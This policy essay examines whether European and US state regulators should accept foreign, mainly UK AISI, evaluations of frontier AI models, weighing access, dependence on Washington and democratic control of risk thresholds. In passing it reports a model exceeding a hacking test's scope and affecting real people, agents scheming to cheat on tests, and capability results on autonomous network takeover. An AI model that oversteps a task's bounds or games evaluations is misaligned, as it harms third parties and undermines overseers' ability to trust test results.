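# Objections to Accepting Foreign AI Evaluations: Regulatory Discretion and Democratic Accountability

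## What it means to accept another government's AI tests

Several governments test frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, to learn whether they could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, for example. When two governments are concerned about the same model, one can run its own tests or accept the other's findings. Accepting them is usually called recognition, or mutual recognition when both governments do it. Recognition avoids duplicate work, but it also moves part of a public decision abroad, and regulators in the European Union and in US states have grounds to object to that.

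In 2026 the US company Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos too dangerous to release. Outside the United States, it let only the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) examine the model. Within a week, as Marta Granados Hernández recounts in an article for the think tank CEPA, the institute had published an evaluation warning that Mythos could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure. Suppose a developer in Anthropic's position adds safeguards and prepares to sell such a model in the European Union and California. Officials in Sacramento and at the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, have the British report. Neither those rules nor California's frontier law requires official approval before sale, but the officials still have to decide whether the developer has dealt properly with the risk, whether to ask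 for more, and whether the British test settles either question.

### From a test to a decision

Before a regulator makes a decision about a model, someone chooses a threat, designs a test for it, draws out what the model can do, records a result and reaches a verdict.

The threat chosen in the Mythos case was hacking, but another institute might have started with biological weapons, or with a model's tendency to deceive the people who run it. Testers do not fully agree even on how to begin. Some work from a "risk model", a theory of how the ability they measure could lead to harm, while others simply measure performance on public benchmarks. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists the use of risk models among the unsettled questions. France's evaluation institute, INESIA, advises testers with limited resources to ask first which decision the work will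 inform, and for whom, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). This advice is sensible, but it makes recognition harder, because a test built around a British decision may not fit a European one.

In test design, testers turn the threat into tasks. For hacking, they might build a simulated company network, decide whether anyone defends it, and define what counts as a break-in. The next step is elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, repeated attempts and computing time. Differences in elicitation can lead two laboratories to report very different results for the same model, even if neither makes a mistake. If a model breaks into the simulated network in one attempt out of ten, a laboratory that allows one attempt will report a success rate of about 10 percent. A laboratory that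 allows ten independent attempts, and counts the test as a success if any of them works, will report 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent.

So a test result has to include, along with the number, which version of the model the testers used, with which tools, whether the safeguards were switched on, and how uncertain the estimate is. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a report for the World Internet Conference, ask evaluators to separate a model's inherent harmful capabilities from the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. That distinction matters a good deal in the imagined sale, because the British testers examined the model before the developer added its new protections.

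The verdict is the decision about whether the measured risk is acceptable, along with any legal consequences. A figure of 65 percent does not determine that decision. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes giving testing and the verdict to different institutions. AI safety institutes and other independent bodies would run the tests, and regulators could eventually use the results to decide whether to authorise deployment. If the tests failed to show that a model was acceptably safe, the regulator could order more tests, more safeguards or further training.

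### Four degrees of acceptance

A regulator can stop at any of several points along this path, and "accepting a foreign test" may mean any of the following.

| Degree of acceptance | What the regulator does with the foreign work | What it still decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Reads the report and perhaps questions the developer about it | Everything, including whether the measurements are sound |
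| Results as evidence | Relies on the measurements without repeating the test | Whether the measured risk is acceptable |
| Verdict | Adopts the foreign decision that the risk is or is not acceptable | Whether to make an exception |
| Equivalence | Treats the whole foreign regime as giving the same protection, for every model it covers | Whether the regime still deserves that standing |

A regulator that could judge for itself has three possible objections to accepting a foreign AI evaluation. Acceptance may give away control over risk thresholds, the levels of capability or expected harm at which a regulator or developer must act. It may also put test methods beyond domestic oversight, and it may let developers choose a lenient tester. Neither the EU nor any US state seems to have publicly rejected a foreign AI evaluation on any of these grounds. The arguments come from scholars, the texts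 of laws and disputes in other fields, and their strength depends on how much the regulator accepts.

A regulator takes on almost no risk by treating a foreign test report only as information. Officials can discount a method they cannot inspect, and a developer gains little from a lenient tester if the regulator can ignore the result.

Problems begin when a regulator counts foreign test results as evidence. It then vouches at home for a measurement it may be unable to reconstruct, and developers have a reason to prefer a laboratory that allows a model one attempt at a task over one that allows ten. The regulator still largely sets its own thresholds, but the foreign tester has chosen which threat to test for. Granados Hernández notes that UK AISI does not cover the full range of prospective threats. A regulator with a wider remit would get no evidence on the rest, and a thorough report on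 hacking could make that gap easy to overlook.

A government that accepts another government's verdict on an AI model also accepts the threshold behind it. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) classes safety thresholds for frontier models among the standards that reflect the "risk appetite and values of like-minded actors", and suggests that a small group of such states should set them. For a wider group that includes China, it gives a more modest example, plans for responding to incidents and recovering from them. If thresholds can be shared only among governments with similar values, a regulator that doubts a foreign government's values are similar to its own has a reason to refuse that government's verdict while still using its measurements.

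Equivalence raises all of the objections together and extends them to future tests. The regulator agrees to accept tests of models that nobody has built yet, and a developer may look for the most lenient tester anywhere in the recognised regime.

### Who tests and who regulates

The higher degrees of acceptance are hard to apply in practice to frontier models because the best-known testers do not issue verdicts. UK AISI has evaluated more than 30 frontier models and has agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for access before deployment. Granados Hernández observes that it cannot impose decisions on companies or governments, though its findings can still lead to changes. She reports that the institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons, and that all of them were fixed before OpenAI released the model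 in 2025.

The institute needs developers' consent to test their models, and it may also need the US government's. In October 2026 the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had asked US developers not to share new models with UK AISI before release and had since reversed that request (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). In early December the British business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls to make independent tests of advanced models compulsory by law, arguing that unilateral British rules could restrict access to technology developed overseas (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026).

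The American counterpart, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also works by agreement. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, lists voluntary testing arrangements with Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Google and Microsoft, and describes a June 2026 executive order that set up a voluntary framework for the government to test certain frontier models. But the US government has not relied only on voluntary arrangements. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes two interventions that summer to restrict or delay access to frontier models, first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and calls them "improvised regulation". A foreign official could read these interventions as American verdicts on the models, but they did not come from a standing approval system that another country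 could recognise.

The AI Office is a regulator. It monitors how developers apply the AI Act, and it can investigate possible infringements and evaluate models itself. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found that both the AI Office and UK AISI develop evaluation tools and watch for new risks, but only the AI Office supervises compliance and pursues breaches. The paper also found that UK AISI had much more experience, having evaluated 16 models by March 2025, when the AI Office had yet to carry out a technical evaluation.

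California regulates mainly through disclosure. Under the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), large frontier developers must publish a framework describing how they approach safety. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying idea, which is that companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and public bodies check the claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws. All three laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026). In September 2026, California added a framework for private verifiers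 and auditors, CIO Dive reported.

A state of this kind would use a British report differently from Brussels. California's officials would compare it with what the developer has said about its own model. If the company had called the risk of cyberattack remote and UK AISI had watched the model break into a defended network, the discrepancy would be worth investigating whatever threshold either government preferred. State lawmakers also have reason to be wary of test scores from any source. The New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), from the lead sponsors of three state laws, cites recent reports of AI agents scheming to cheat on tests.

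### Cooperation on methods

The testers meet in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United Kingdom is its coordinator in 2026. The Network grew out of the Seoul Statement, in which its signatories promised "complementarity and interoperability" between institutes. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) pointed out before the first meeting that the Statement did not specify any mechanisms for this.

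Since then the Network has concentrated on how to measure. Its members agree that evaluators should state their objectives in advance, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, describe how they elicited each result and estimate the uncertainty. At a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, they presented their first guidance document, written for third-party evaluators. It covers how to choose benchmarks, what settings to run the model with, how to score its answers and what records to keep. Two institutes that followed it could more easily explain a gap like the one between 10 and 65 percent in the earlier example, because each would report how many attempts it had allowed.

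This comparability helps a regulator use a foreign result but does not oblige it to do so. UK AISI's accounts of the Network's work describe no duty on any member to accept another's findings. As a member, the EU can help write the guidance and still decide for itself what a British result proves under European law.

### Agreements and proposals for recognition

As of December 2026, no government appears to be bound to accept another's evaluations of frontier models. Agreements between individual institutes stay close to the Network's model. For instance, the agreement between the British and Australian institutes covers best practice in evaluation and sharing research findings, according to UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with the Australian AI Safety Institute*.

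Political leaders have recently called for more AI testing without settling whose tests should count. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the office of Finland's president on 21 September, asks companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment by independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. It also asks governments to coordinate common standards and give every region access to "trusted evaluation", and UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the signatories as leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission. The United States and the United Kingdom, home to CAISI and UK AISI, had not signed as of 22 September. If governments do make testing mandatory, developers will have to repeat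 the same tests for different governments unless some governments accept others' results.

On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). They pledged to build a common evaluation framework, publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a shared public repository. The declaration refers to safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", so each government still decides which standards it recognises. The signatories include the United Kingdom and France but not the United States or the European Commission. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the initiative lacked teeth.

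Thurnherr and colleagues make the most specific proposal for Europe. In a table of ways for UK AISI and the AI Office to work together, they suggest that the two "mutually recognise evaluation results". The same table has each side set its risk thresholds to fit domestic priorities and risk tolerance, so each would accept the other's results but decide for itself whether the risk is acceptable. The two would still work separately on evaluations that need sensitive information or privileged model access, and on second readings of results where the method is uncertain. The proposal is an outline of options, and they call for more detailed guidance on how to carry them out.

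Qiao and colleagues would move more slowly, starting with exchanges on method and joint evaluations before exploring mutual recognition of results. Their survey of 24 countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom, gives some idea of how far countries are from mutual recognition. Fewer than 30 percent had relatively stable arrangements for recognising certification, resolving disputes and enforcing rules across borders. The indicator combines all three and does not isolate frontier evaluations, so at best it measures general readiness.

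Companies also have reasons to like the idea of governments accepting each other's tests. Scale AI, which sells model evaluations, announced a partnership with CAISI's predecessor under which developers could test a model once and, if they chose, share the results with a global network of institutes. The arrangement didn't commit the institutes to using the results in any particular way. Anthropic has argued that a sound system of third-party testing would let countries coordinate through shared standards and mutual recognition agreements.

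OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has made the most far-reaching proposal. Axios summarises it as a US-led international forum that would certify countries, companies and safety standards, with access to frontier models and markets as leverage for compliance. Certifying a country means judging its whole regulatory regime, so the plan falls near the equivalence end of the scale. For a European regulator, it would also mean that a US-led forum decided which countries' oversight was good enough.

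## Why a regulator might rely on foreign tests, and what dependence risks

A regulator may accept a foreign test because it lacks the people, the secret knowledge or the access to the model that it would need to run a good test itself. In spring 2026, several European authorities could not get access to the model that worried them most.

### The Mythos access gap

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited access to selected technology and cybersecurity companies through Project Glasswing. UK AISI was able to test the model. The Decoder reported that Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, had gained meaningful insight into how the model worked from conversations with Anthropic but had no chance to try it. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, declined to comment on whether it was in contact with the company. Gizmodo's *European Cyber Agencies Feel Left Out of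 Anthropic’s Spooky AI Party* reports that Politico approached eight agencies in continental Europe and found a good deal of frustration.

The European Commission did little better. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that after four or five meetings with Anthropic, the Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, still would not speculate about access. OpenAI, meanwhile, offered the Commission its new model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, on its own initiative. Regnier took the situation as proof that the EU had been right to pass its AI and cybersecurity laws, but a voluntary offer is weak evidence for that.

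The gap then narrowed. On 1 June, almost eight weeks after the announcement, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would join Project Glasswing. By September the agency was testing the later model Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

An official in Brussels or Bonn who wanted measurements during those eight weeks could turn to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which reports two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag exercises, a model has to exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden data. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 percent of attempts at expert level, where no model had completed a task before April 2025. The other test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network,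 from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which the institute estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

The official knew from this report that an existing model could sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network once someone had given it access. That is enough to justify telling hospitals and ministries to install their security updates, and the official could do so without ever using the model.

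More generally, decision theory shows that free information a decision-maker can ignore cannot, on average, make the decision worse, provided the decision-maker judges its reliability correctly. A regulator that treated three successes in ten attempts as a precise measurement would be making a mistake, because the usual 95 percent interval for the true success rate runs from about 7 to 65 percent. If a second laboratory repeated the test under the same conditions and also saw three successes in ten, the combined results would narrow that range to roughly 12 to 54 percent. Repeating a test can therefore add useful information even when the first laboratory did everything right.

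A regulator can also rely more on a foreign report that a model is dangerous than on one that suggests it is safe. If a foreign tester reports that a model took over a network, the regulator knows the model can do it, and a clumsy tester would have been less likely to get that result. If the tester reports that the model failed, the regulator has to ask how hard the tester tried. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, called Cooling Tower, which involved industrial control systems. The institute warned against reading much into that, because the model had got stuck on the ordinary IT parts of the exercise. It also expected scores to keep rising if testers allowed more than the 100 million tokens (small chunks of text) it had budgeted for each attempt. The argument that a foreign report is better than nothing is therefore strongest when the report is alarming, and a foreign test has to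 meet a much higher standard if a developer wants to use it as evidence that a model is safe.

### Scarce testers and secret knowledge

Even with access to the model, a European regulator would have struggled to produce the British results. The institute has tracked hacking ability since 2023, building harder tests as models outgrew the old ones. It knew that 22 steps was a large advance because it had run the same simulation on earlier models. A new laboratory could copy the simulation, but it would also have to test the older models to judge how large an advance its first score showed. Testing one model in one simulation can take as many as a billion tokens, at 100 million for each of ten attempts.

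Few regulators have the staff to evaluate AI models themselves. ENISA is not a large organisation, as The Next Web notes, and the AI Office began technical evaluation later than UK AISI. Accepting foreign results would let such a body assign its few testers to risks that nobody else is examining. If the AI Office accepts UK AISI's hacking results, its own staff can study a threat that UK AISI has not tested, and Europe ends up with more evidence than if both had run tests on the same simulated network. This is probably the best argument for acceptance, because it appeals even to a regulator that cares only about protecting its own public.

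Some tests also require information that is often classified, such as which answers from a model would help someone build a nuclear or biological weapon. A civilian regulator or a US state may have few people cleared to see it. For hacking tests, UK AISI can draw on colleagues at the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's authority on cyber defence. A foreign regulator cannot hire those people and is unlikely to be shown what they know, so for the most sensitive threats it may have to rely on another government's conclusion or go without one.

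### Fewer hands on the model

Testers often need a more dangerous version of a model than the public gets. They switch off its safeguards to find out what it can do without them, and they may give it tools and a network connection. Every laboratory that works this way is another place where someone could steal access or a test could get out of control.

Suppose each testing body has a 2 percent chance of a serious lapse in a given year, and the lapses are independent. If all ten members of the international network of institutes tested every model themselves, the chance of at least one lapse that year would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent, compared with 2 percent if only one body did the testing. The 2 percent figure is invented, but the risk grows with the number of testers whatever the figure.

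Developers and journalists have raised the problem of model security with European authorities. ICTbusiness' *EU Pushes for Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that Anthropic required another 150 companies in 15 countries to meet its security conditions before it gave them access to Mythos. Politico asked the Commission how it would protect a model if the AI Office or ENISA got one. Regnier promised to take the necessary precautions but gave no specifics, according to The Decoder.

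The best-documented accident, however, happened at UK AISI, the tester that everyone else would be relying on. In August 2026 the institute disclosed that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the intended scope of a hacking exercise and affected real people and organisations. This happened in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The cyber safeguards were off, and the institute had deliberately left the model connected to the internet, which was its standard practice at the time but no longer is.

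If the most experienced government laboratory can lose control of a test in a fifth of its runs, as happened here, having ten less experienced laboratories run such tests is worrying, which favours accepting foreign results. But expertise did not prevent the accident, so a regulator that relies on British tests should want to know how the British run them. The case for acceptance seems stronger, provided that the expert laboratory learns from its mistakes and publishes them, as UK AISI did.

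### The American request to withhold models

The case for acceptance has so far assumed that the expert tester will keep receiving models to test, an assumption that failed in September 2026.

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, for approved partners only. UK AISI had not received the model for testing beforehand, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). The company had never before bypassed the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of US organisations and that it was working with the US government to widen access. OpenAI released its most advanced model, Astra, two days later, and UK AISI did test that model.

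On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the British testers until the United States had reviewed them. Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to a Reuters report carried in Deccan Chronicle (*White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026).

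The stated reason was that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners. The senior official added that the developers were American companies and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Neither reason was a criticism of British testing, so a regulator could have reviewed every detail of UK AISI's methods, found them excellent, and still not have anticipated this.

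The effect of the request is harder to establish. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) places Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 after a White House request in late September. The dates do not fit, because the model had launched more than three weeks before Politico's story. The White House may have made the request privately much earlier, which would match the official's remark about a standing policy. But then it is strange that UK AISI was testing Astra at about the same time. Anthropic may also have had its own reasons. It declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

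The pre-release test of Mythos 5.1 is the only one that UK AISI is known to have missed. This is probably connected to the request, but the connection has not been proven. Three more models came out on 22 September: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked the request to these launches, but neither company had answered the magazine's questions before publication.

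The Telegraph reported the reversal on 11 October. According to Kommersant's summary of the story, the reversal followed lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and UK AISI was to receive models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI before their release. Representatives for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose account appeared in The Straits Times.

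### What a dependent regulator would have lost

Suppose the AI Office had decided in August to rely on UK AISI for evidence about hacking. In September it would have had no British report on Mythos 5.1, because of decisions made in the United States. It would have had no part in those decisions and no agreement with Washington to invoke. It could have asked London to complain on its behalf, but Narayan was lobbying for British access, and the AI Office would have had to wait for the result.

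The practical loss this time was small. Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to US organisations, so European officials had no urgent decision to make about it, and the request lapsed within weeks. The same interruption would have done more damage if the model had been on general sale in Europe, and more still to a regulator that had let its own testers go, because a government can withdraw access in an afternoon, faster than anyone can assemble a testing team.

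September was not the first time. In June, an order from the Commerce Department made Anthropic block all foreign users from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The British government spent a weekend lobbying for an exemption, but a source close to Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance", according to Stan's *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (2026). Washington later lifted the order. Also in June, it asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small set of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). By August, the companies' lists of trusted partners needed government approval, CNBC's sources said, although the White House described participation as voluntary (The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reports both accounts).

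These episodes took different legal forms, and the administration backed down in some of them, but together they make it hard to treat September as an isolated event. IAPP reported that an Anthropic representative told members of the European Parliament that the company was working with the US government on a "sustainable framework" for customers and governments abroad. This suggests that Anthropic expects Washington to have a say in who sees its models.

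### Whether testing at home would be safer

Defenders of acceptance can reasonably reply that, unless a law compels developers to hand over their models, a domestic laboratory depends on the same voluntary access as a foreign one. ENISA got Mythos because Anthropic agreed to provide it, after months of talks. The June order covered all foreign access to the two models, so a European tester would have been shut out along with the British. CAISI also depends on voluntary access, and in 2026 the US government renegotiated its agreements with developers, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). On this view, a regulator that builds its own laboratory spends a great deal of money and is still just as exposed to losing access.

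For access before release, the reply is largely right. A regulator with its own laboratory still needs access to the model. A second route to the model helps only if the two routes can fail separately. If the British and European agreements each had a 10 percent chance of collapsing in a given year, for unrelated reasons, both would collapse in about 1 percent of years. If the same decision in Washington would end both agreements, the chance of losing both stays near 10 percent.

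The reply is much weaker once a model is on sale. Anyone with an account could start testing Claude Opus 5.5 on the day it launched. They would be testing with the safeguards on and with less information than an institute working with the developer, but a competent team could still learn something about what ordinary users can make the model do. A regulator that only reads foreign reports has to wait for them. A smaller benefit of employing testers is that they help the regulator tell a strong foreign report from a weak one.

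Legal powers could also separate the two cases. A regulator that can compel a developer to provide a model, as the AI Office can under the AI Act, does not have to rely on the developer's goodwill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the British government proposed a power to inspect AI companies and test their platforms. Such powers bind the company but not its home government. If the US government forbids what the EU demands, the developer has to disobey one of them or leave a market.

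### The British argument against compulsory tests

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary who rejected compulsory tests in Britain, told the BBC on 6 December that a legal step which lost Britain its access to frontier models "would be counterproductive" (quoted in Faisal, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*, 2026). The models come first from the United States and then, after a delay, from China, so no country could legislate for them alone. Reynolds pointed instead to Britain's existing oversight of each industry (EconoTimes, *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight*, 2026).

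Reynolds's argument about British law also bears on whether governments should accept one another's tests, though he did not discuss that question. If a medium-sized country risks losing access to models by demanding its own tests, it seems prudent to use the results of a tester that developers already trust.

The events of 2026 give him some support. Britain, which relied on voluntary cooperation, had access to Mythos in April, while the EU, which had the AI Act, waited until at least June. But UK AISI also had years of practice and an existing relationship with Anthropic, and either could explain the difference even if the law played no part. The AI Act also did not stop OpenAI from volunteering a model to the Commission, or Anthropic from eventually giving ENISA access.

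The events of the summer are harder for Reynolds to explain. Britain had no compulsory testing when the Commerce Department cut off foreign access in June, or when the White House made its request in September, so holding back from legislation did not protect its access to the models. Reynolds could answer that a testing law would have made both episodes worse. Perhaps it would have, but then restraint only reduces the risk he describes, and Britain still depends on decisions in Washington.

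His warning also carries less weight elsewhere. A developer that pulled out of the European Union would lose more than one that left Britain, because the EU market is far larger. Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters in San Francisco, so California officials who relied on UK AISI would depend on a British body for information about models built in their own state. The White House could cut off that information by asking the developers not to send their models abroad, so a tester inside the United States would be a safer choice for those officials.

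## The objection that risk thresholds are a domestic choice

Even if UK AISI received every new model on time and Washington never interfered again, so that the supply of test reports was secure, a European or Californian regulator could still object to accepting a foreign decision that a model is safe enough to release. How much risk a public should bear is a political question, and on this view only that public's own representatives have the standing to answer it.

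A laboratory can estimate how often a model breaks into a network, but it cannot measure whether getting a better coding assistant six months sooner justifies a small chance of a blackout in Lombardy. The people who would lose electricity may not be the people who would profit from the assistant, and a democracy settles that kind of conflict through elections, courts and lobbying. Italians can vote out Italian ministers who get the answer wrong, but they cannot vote out British ministers. A pass issued by a foreign government also reflects that government's priorities, some of which may be self-interested, because a country loses jobs and tax revenue when its own companies release a model late.

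No official in the EU or a US state appears to have made this argument against a foreign AI evaluation. World trade law accepts a version of it for food safety and animal and plant health, where a World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement lets each member choose the level of protection it considers appropriate. In 1998, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the EU's ban on hormone-treated beef because the EU had not based it on a proper risk assessment, but the ruling left the EU free to choose its own level of protection.

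### One measurement, two verdicts

Simple arithmetic shows how two competent regulators can disagree about the same test result. Let p be the probability that releasing a model leads to a disaster, L the loss if it does, and C the value of the benefits the public would miss if the release were delayed. A regulator that weighs only these things blocks the release when p × L is greater than C, so its threshold is p* = C/L.

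In this example with invented numbers, two regulators reach different decisions, though neither has made a mistake about the evidence. Both accept the same measurement, p = 2 percent, and agree that L = 1,000, so both expect a loss of 20 from release. The first puts the loss from delay at 10, which gives a threshold of 10/1,000, or 1 percent, so it blocks the model. The second puts the loss from delay at 40, which gives a threshold of 4 percent, so it allows the model.

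If the first regulator adopts the second's pass, its public takes on an expected loss of 20 to avoid a delay that it counts as a loss of only 10. The two regulators would disagree only about models between 1 and 4 percent, since both would allow a safer model and block a more dangerous one. But the second regulator can safely accept any pass from the first, because a model that satisfies a 1 percent threshold also satisfies a 4 percent one. So the objection applies to passes from a more lenient authority, or from one whose threshold outsiders don't know.

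Choosing a value for L is as political as choosing one for C. If the first regulator counted more kinds of harm from the same disaster and raised L to 2,000, its threshold would fall to 0.5 percent. Legislatures make part of this choice when they specify which harms count.

### Which harms count

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident also has to happen in one of a few listed ways. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (2026) shows that New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as amended, copies this definition.

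The EU AI Act's term, "systemic risk", is much wider and has no casualty figure. The Act's Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can sign to help show compliance, names four risks that every signatory has to assess.

| | California and New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Models in scope | Trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations; New York adds that the model must have some connection to the state | General-purpose models with the most advanced capabilities, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
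| Harm that counts | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident | A significant impact on the EU market because of the model's reach, or because of harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole |
| Routes to that harm | Expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks or serious crimes by a model without meaningful human oversight; escape from control | In the Code: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation |
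| Who sets the risk threshold | The developer | The developer, which must justify it to the AI Office |

An attack that killed 30 people and caused $600 million in damage would fall below both of California's figures, but Europeans could well treat the risk of such an attack as systemic. Under the Code, developers should also assess the risk of a campaign that uses a model to manipulate voters, even though it might injure nobody and damage no property. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison which found that "catastrophic risk" has no direct counterpart in the EU regime.

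California and New York define cyberattack risk more narrowly than the EU Code does. The two states count a cyberattack only when the model acts with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. A model that makes a human hacker much more effective does not count, although one that gives a human expert-level help with a biological weapon does. The EU Code's description of cyber offence includes lowering the barriers for malicious people. A test of what a model can do alone would therefore cover most of what California regulators need to know about hacking, but only part of what EU regulators need to know.

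A foreign tester's choice of threats will match some of these definitions better than others, and its verdict will reflect the harms its own government cares about. Both points support the objection. Whether American and European regulators currently set the thresholds they would be giving away is a separate question.

### Who sets the threshold now

The figure of 50 deaths describes how big a disaster has to be, but none of the three laws sets a p*, the probability of such a disaster at which a developer has to hold a model back.

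SB 53 requires large developers to describe, in a safety framework, how they define and assess the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has almost the same wording and refers to thresholds "used by the large frontier developer". According to Gluck, neither law requires a particular test. The attorney general in each state can seek a penalty from a large developer that breaks its own framework, of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York. A company that set its threshold at 4 percent and kept to it would be complying, even if most Californians would have preferred 1 percent.

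The EU asks for more, in that signatories of the Code have to describe and justify how they decide whether a systemic risk is acceptable, usually by defining tiers of capability. They also promise not to go ahead with a model whose risks they judge unacceptable. But the developer still sets the tiers and decides which risks are acceptable. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the Code leaves companies discretion over what counts as an adequate justification and how much of it to give.

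Before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, for example, OpenAI judged that the model had reached "Critical", the top level on the company's own scale of hacking ability, and chose the safeguards. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), OpenAI published the model's system card on 17 November and told The Guardian that it had launched the model with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for people who wanted broader access. Two weeks later UK AISI, a public body, published test results that supported the rating, but OpenAI had written the scale and made the decision to release the model.

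If California officials now adopted the British government's verdict on a model, they would mostly be replacing a threshold set by a company with one set by a government. Californians cannot vote for either, but the British government is accountable to British voters. The claim that recognition would take an existing power away from US states is therefore weak.

New York's history restores some of the objection's force. FPF's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) records that the version of the RAISE Act passed by the legislature in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The governor negotiated the removal of this vague legal threshold and signed the amended text on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amended act takes effect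 on 1 January 2027. Legislators could write such a ban again, and a standing promise to accept foreign verdicts would get in the way. California has already attached a condition to a much smaller concession. Its law, as reproduced in *California SB 53* (2025) in the AGORA archive of AI laws, lets the state accept federal incident-reporting rules only if they are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" its own.

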